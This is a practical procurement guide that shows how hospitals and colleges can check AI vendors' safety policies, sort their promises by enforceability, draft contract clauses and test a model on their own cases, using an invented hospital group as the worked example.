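| Shown by what evidence? | The company's summary | Records of the steps it took | The private report, answers to questions and sometimes the reviewer's own tests | Documents, and access to the model or its source code |
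| Judged by whom? | The company | An auditor the company hires | A reviewer the company selects and the trust approves | The regulator, with appeal to a court |
| With what consequence? | Possible criticism | Correction, if the company agrees | Public disagreement, with no duty to act on it | Fines or limits on selling the model |
| Changeable by whom? | The company | The company | The company, after consulting the trust | Legislators |

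## What a procurement team can check and ask for

A hospital or university can read what an AI vendor has published, ask questions before signing, test the product on its own work and negotiate the contract. It can't inspect the vendor's source code or put its own reviewers inside the company.

### How buyers assess AI vendors now

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the fact sheet that the San José coalition of public agencies asks AI vendors to complete. It is based on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and on a review of 39 completed fact sheets.

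Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 fact sheets got the top score for this. But 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Most also disclosed little or nothing useful about training data. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer can't tell from this what the questions were or who marked the answers.

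The interviews help explain these omissions. Vendors treated the fact sheet partly as an advertisement, because the coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed ones. They also worried that competitors would learn their methods through public records requests. Companies that build on another developer's model often didn't have the information. Agencies often used SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates instead. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the fact sheet to start a conversation and adding independent audits, pilots or other tests. They recruited interviewees mainly through the coalition, so agencies outside it may do less checking.

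Colleges also focus on data. In May 2025, EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, polled its members and got 270 responses. About half (49 percent) said their purchasing process accounted for AI products. The most common subjects of review were data security and legal compliance (86 percent each), while only 30 percent mentioned algorithmic bias. Of those with an AI process, 36 percent reviewed products again after buying them, or about 18 percent of all respondents. At most of these institutions, a vendor could replace the model after the purchase without anyone reviewing the new one.

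*Fairness Theatre* (2026) lists low-cost purchases, subscriptions and donations among the ways AI enters public bodies without review. The Australian law firm Allens says in its *Guide to AI procurement* (2025) that suppliers may also start using AI without telling their customers. A buyer should therefore list the AI products it already uses before checking a new vendor.

### Step one: read the public record

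A buyer can check eight things without the vendor's help. A missing item sometimes means the vendor broke a promise, but often nobody required the document.

| What to find | Where to look | What it means if missing |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's version and effective date | The vendor's safety policy page | The buyer has no public standard to compare with the vendor's conduct, or can't identify one in a contract |
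| The change log and earlier versions | The same page, or the end of the framework | The vendor may have changed its promises without explanation, so look for old copies in a web archive |
| Whether the framework covers this model | The framework's scope and the models named in the risk report | The vendor's safety claims may concern a different model |
| The latest system card | The model's release page | The vendor may have released the model before publishing its test results |
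| The latest risk report | The safety policy page | A broken promise if the vendor set a deadline, but many vendors never promised a report |
| Overdue or changed goals | The roadmap and its archive | Little, because hardly any vendors publish a roadmap |
| Outside reviews | The reviewer's own website, then the system card | Perhaps nobody outside has checked, or the vendor blocked publication; ask which |
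| Documents required by law | The vendor's legal or transparency pages | The vendor may be too small for the law to apply; otherwise, the buyer can alert the regulator |

A contract should identify a vendor's policy by version number and effective date, because the date the policy page was last updated can be different. As of early December, Anthropic's policy page was last updated on December 2, but the policy itself took effect on July 8. Anthropic links marked-up copies that show what changed in several versions, but in May its page had none for version 3.0, the rewrite that dropped the general promise to pause, so a buyer who read only the marked-up copies would have missed the biggest change.

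A model can also be hard to find in a risk report if the report uses a temporary name for it. Anthropic's August risk report covers two successors to Claude Mythos 5 as Model 1 and Model 2, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Someone buying a model released after August should ask Anthropic whether the report covers it under one of those temporary names. The 186-page report has separate sections on unreleased models and on changes to Anthropic's policy, so a buyer can find both without reading all of it.

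A buyer can find overdue goals by comparing each goal's target date with the date in earlier versions. Anthropic's archive of former goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), gives the date the company set each version. No current goal was overdue on December 5.

The buyer should save a dated copy of everything it relies on. If the vendor later changes a page, the copy will show what the buyer read before signing.

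### Step two: sort the promises

Lakeside Health, an invented group of five hospitals, plans to spend $480,000 a year on Claude through a cloud reseller. Its doctors will use Claude to draft discharge summaries, which list a patient's medicines and doses. Lakeside has lawyers and pharmacists but no AI researchers.

Lakeside collects ten safety statements and asks the eight questions about each. The reseller's contract, for example, contains an enforceable duty. The reseller (who) must give Lakeside (to whom) written notice within 48 hours (deadline) of learning of a breach of patient data (trigger). The date of the notice and the reseller's records would show whether it complied (evidence). An arbitrator would decide any dispute (judge) and could award damages up to a year's fees (consequence). Both parties must agree to any change (changeable by whom).

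Lakeside can classify most statements using two of the answers. If Lakeside could get a remedy for a breach, the statement is an enforceable duty. If it has no remedy but could tell whether the company kept its word, the statement is a checkable promise. Lakeside should treat everything else as an aspiration, even if it says "will".

The reseller's statements in the table are invented. Anthropic's are paraphrased from its policy, roadmap and archive.

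| Statement | Made by | Result | Gap for Lakeside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice within 48 hours of learning of a patient data breach | Reseller's contract | Enforceable duty | The 48 hours start only when the reseller finds out |
| A security audit report each year on request | Reseller's contract | Enforceable duty | The report doesn't cover medical errors |
| No training on Lakeside's data | Reseller's contract | Enforceable duty, but hard to check | The reseller can't see what Anthropic trains on |
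| Reasonable efforts to pass on news of model changes | Reseller's contract | Enforceable duty, but vague | No deadline, and Anthropic may not tell the reseller |
| A risk report every three to six months | Anthropic's policy | Checkable promise | The report covers catastrophic risks, not wrong doses |
| Proposals on the pace of AI development by January 15, or an explanation | Anthropic's roadmap | Checkable promise | Almost no bearing on a hospital |
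| Equal or stronger protections against weapons misuse over time | Anthropic's policy | Aspiration, for this buyer | Lakeside can't measure the protections |
| An explanation of new data retention practices for some future models | Anthropic's archive | Aspiration | No date, though patient data may be affected |
| An updated public Constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on a new text | Anthropic's archive | Aspiration | Internal use also starts the 90 days, and outsiders can't see it |
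| "Safety you can trust" | Reseller's brochure | Aspiration | Too vague to prove false |

Lakeside can enforce four duties, but none covers its main worry, a summary that lists the wrong dose. It also has no firm deadline for being told about a new model and no right to leave if safeguards weaken. Anthropic's most precise statement, about policy proposals, is almost useless to a hospital.

Lakeside can learn more about wrong doses by testing the model than by relying on a promise. Its pharmacists could take 300 old cases, remove the patients' names, have the model draft the summaries and count the serious errors. At ten minutes a case, that would take 50 hours. If they found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. (With no errors in *n* random cases, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.) For a group that writes 60,000 summaries a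 year, that could mean 600 serious errors, so a pharmacist should still check the doses. Lakeside should keep the 300 cases and run them again whenever the model changes.

### Step three: put the missing duties in the contract

The six draft clauses below are starting points for a lawyer. "Vendor" means whichever company signs. Lakeside should ask Anthropic itself to sign the clauses that a reseller can't carry out. The clauses belong in the order form, with a sentence stating that they override the vendor's other terms.

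> **Safety policy.** The vendor will carry out the duties in the attached Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. A later version does not reduce these duties unless the customer agrees in writing.

This clause brings the policy into the contract and fixes the version, but it makes only the policy's duties binding, not its aims. Anthropic would probably object that it can't follow different versions for thousands of customers. Lakeside could then ask it to promise only a few listed duties, such as publishing risk reports on time. Or the contract could use version 3.4 only as a baseline for judging whether a later version is weaker.

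> **Notice of changes.** The vendor will send the customer a marked-up copy of each new version of the policy within five business days of adopting it. It will give 30 days' written notice before it replaces the customer's model or weakens a safeguard listed in Schedule A. In an emergency, it may give notice up to two business days after the change.

Allens warns buyers about linked terms that vendors can update whenever they like. The marked-up copy matters because the vendor must send it even if it thinks the change weakens nothing. For example, a customer might have disagreed that Anthropic's 2025 change to its insider exclusions was minor. A vendor may worry that announcing changes to safeguards would help attackers, so the parties can list only the safeguards the customer relies on and let the vendor leave out technical details.

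> **Right to leave.** If the vendor weakens the policy or a listed safeguard, or breaks a promise in these clauses, the customer may end the contract within 90 days of finding out. The vendor will refund fees for the unused period and, if the customer asks, keep the current model available at the current price for up to six months.

Lakeside wouldn't have to prove a loss. If it had paid $480,000 for the year and left after five months, it would get back $280,000. The six months are there because, as Allens notes, an AI system can take longer to replace than ordinary software. This clause is also useful against a reseller, which can refund money even though it can't control Anthropic.

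The vendor will probably object that a customer could use a trivial edit to escape a deal it regretted. A fair compromise would let the customer leave only if the vendor changes a listed safeguard and does not reverse the change within 30 days.

> **Incidents.** The vendor will notify the customer's named contact within 72 hours after the vendor, or a supplier it uses for the service, first learns of a breach exposing the customer's data, a listed safeguard failing for more than 24 hours, or a model fault that has seriously harmed a patient or is likely to. The first notice may be brief.

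This list covers more than personal data, and the same deadline applies to every company in the chain. A reseller might agree only to pass on warnings promptly, which would leave Lakeside dependent on what Anthropic chooses to tell the reseller.

> **Outside reviews.** The vendor will give the customer a copy of any outside review of the model's safety or of the vendor's compliance with the policy within ten business days of receiving it. The vendor may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe what it removed and why.

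Lakeside could use this clause to get the results of Anthropic's yearly procedural audit, which the public may never see. The vendor may answer that its agreement with the reviewer is confidential. Lakeside could then offer to read the review under a confidentiality agreement, or accept a letter stating the reviewer's conclusions and any unresolved disagreements.

> **Disputes.** If the parties disagree about whether the vendor has kept these promises, an independent expert chosen by both will decide within 30 days. If they cannot agree on an expert within ten days, the arbitration body named in this contract will choose one. The vendor will show the expert the relevant records. The decision binds both parties unless an arbitrator overturns it.

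Having an expert decide a dispute takes the decision away from the vendor and is faster than a full arbitration. The expert can also see the vendor's records, which Lakeside cannot. The vendor will worry about its secrets, so the expert should sign a confidentiality agreement and report only the decision and brief reasons. Experts are expensive, so the parties may want to reserve this procedure for disputes about refunds or termination.

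Some lawyers would ask for much more than Lakeside's draft does. The National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) suggests a warranty that outputs will be accurate and free of known biases. No developer could honestly promise that a language model will never make a mistake. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. Lakeside's draft mostly asks for information and a way to leave the contract, which a vendor can provide without guaranteeing how the model behaves.

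Someone at Lakeside also has to use these rights after the contract is signed. The National Law Review recommends a new risk review at least once a year, and sooner after a major change to the model. Lakeside could repeat step one every three months and put each vendor deadline in a named employee's calendar.

### How much bargaining power matters

Lakeside's $480,000 is a large contract for a hospital group, but Anthropic took in that much about every four minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If 20 similar groups bought together, their combined $9.6 million would equal only about 75 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The groups would probably have much more influence over a reseller, for which $9.6 million could be a major account.

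Even state governments mostly sign standard language. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzed AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classified 77 percent of their provisions as boilerplate. Only 5.3 percent concerned transparency, and 2.4 percent concerned fairness and accountability. It gives the sample size as "thousands" of contracts in one place and "over 1000" in another. The percentages also don't measure how strong the clauses are, which matters because one strong audit clause can be worth more than ten vague ones.

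States often pool their purchasing, with one state negotiating a contract that others can adopt. This saves smaller governments the cost of negotiating, but the federation warns that it can lock many of them into the same bad terms. A hospital joining a pooled contract should therefore check the safety clauses before signing and ask whether members can add their own.

The table gives rough expectations, because companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate.

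| Subject | Small customer on standard terms | Large or pooled buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | A saved copy, with no duty to follow it | A few listed duties, or a dated baseline |
| Notice of changes | Update emails and its own regular checks | Written notice before a model changes |
| Leaving | Monthly payment, so it has little to lose | A refund and time to move |
| Incidents | The standard notice of personal data breaches | A longer list of incidents |
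| Outside reviews | Public reviews and standard audit reports | Confidential copies or a reviewer's letter |
| Disputes | The vendor's standard procedure | Perhaps an independent expert |

A small customer can improve its position without changing the contract. It can avoid preview products, which come with much lower liability limits, and decline a discount for paying a year in advance. It can also send its questions by email and keep the answers. If the contract excludes earlier statements, those answers may not be enforceable, but a salesperson may answer more carefully in writing, and a regulator could take an interest in a false answer.

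### When the vendor refuses

If a vendor won't cover claims over inaccurate outputs, the National Law Review suggests negotiating for error detection or human review instead. For data breaches and similar harms, it suggests a "supercap", a multiple of the normal limit on damages. If the normal limit is one year's fees and the multiple is three, Lakeside could recover up to $1.44 million instead of $480,000. The National Law Review also treats a vendor's refusal to allow a pilot, or to explain how a system arrives at its outputs, as a possible warning sign.

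How much a buyer should demand depends on how the tool will be used. Wall argues in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that even the light version of the EU's clauses may be excessive for a tool that writes marketing copy, where the worst result is a poor campaign. He also accepts substitutes, such as a vendor's existing security terms. Lakeside could reasonably accept the standard contract for that kind of tool. For discharge summaries, it should insist on at least notice of model changes and a practical way to leave.

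If the vendor won't agree to those two terms, Lakeside can realistically pick another vendor, use the model only for less dangerous work, or go ahead with more safeguards of its own. If it goes ahead, a senior manager should record which terms the vendor refused and why the hospital accepted the risk. That record will help at renewal, when Lakeside may have more choice.

### What a buyer cannot check from outside

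No clause or public document lets a customer measure a company's internal security. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said the delay wasn't a response to a specific incident. When training starts in January, customers will have little except the company's word that its security has improved.

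Customers also can't tell which unreleased models a company has. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily by August, and SC Media learned about it from the company's own report. A developer that publishes no such report could use a more capable model for months without its customers knowing.

The same is true of safeguards on internal systems. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had left its biological weapons filters off for 11 months on contractor platforms, covering 133 million exchanges. Lakeside's incident clause wouldn't have required a notice, because those platforms were not part of the hospital's service. A clause that applied to every safety failure at the company would be very hard to negotiate, and Lakeside would have no way of knowing about a failure that Anthropic didn't disclose.

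Asking the reseller doesn't solve this. Some vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't answer questions about the underlying model because its developer hadn't given them the information. If a reseller confidently describes Anthropic's internal security, Lakeside should ask how it knows.

Lakeside can limit its own losses from failures it can't see. It can remove names from records, check every dose, and keep staff ready to write summaries by hand for a week if the service has to stop. These precautions protect the hospital and its patients, but not people elsewhere who are harmed by a stolen or misused model.
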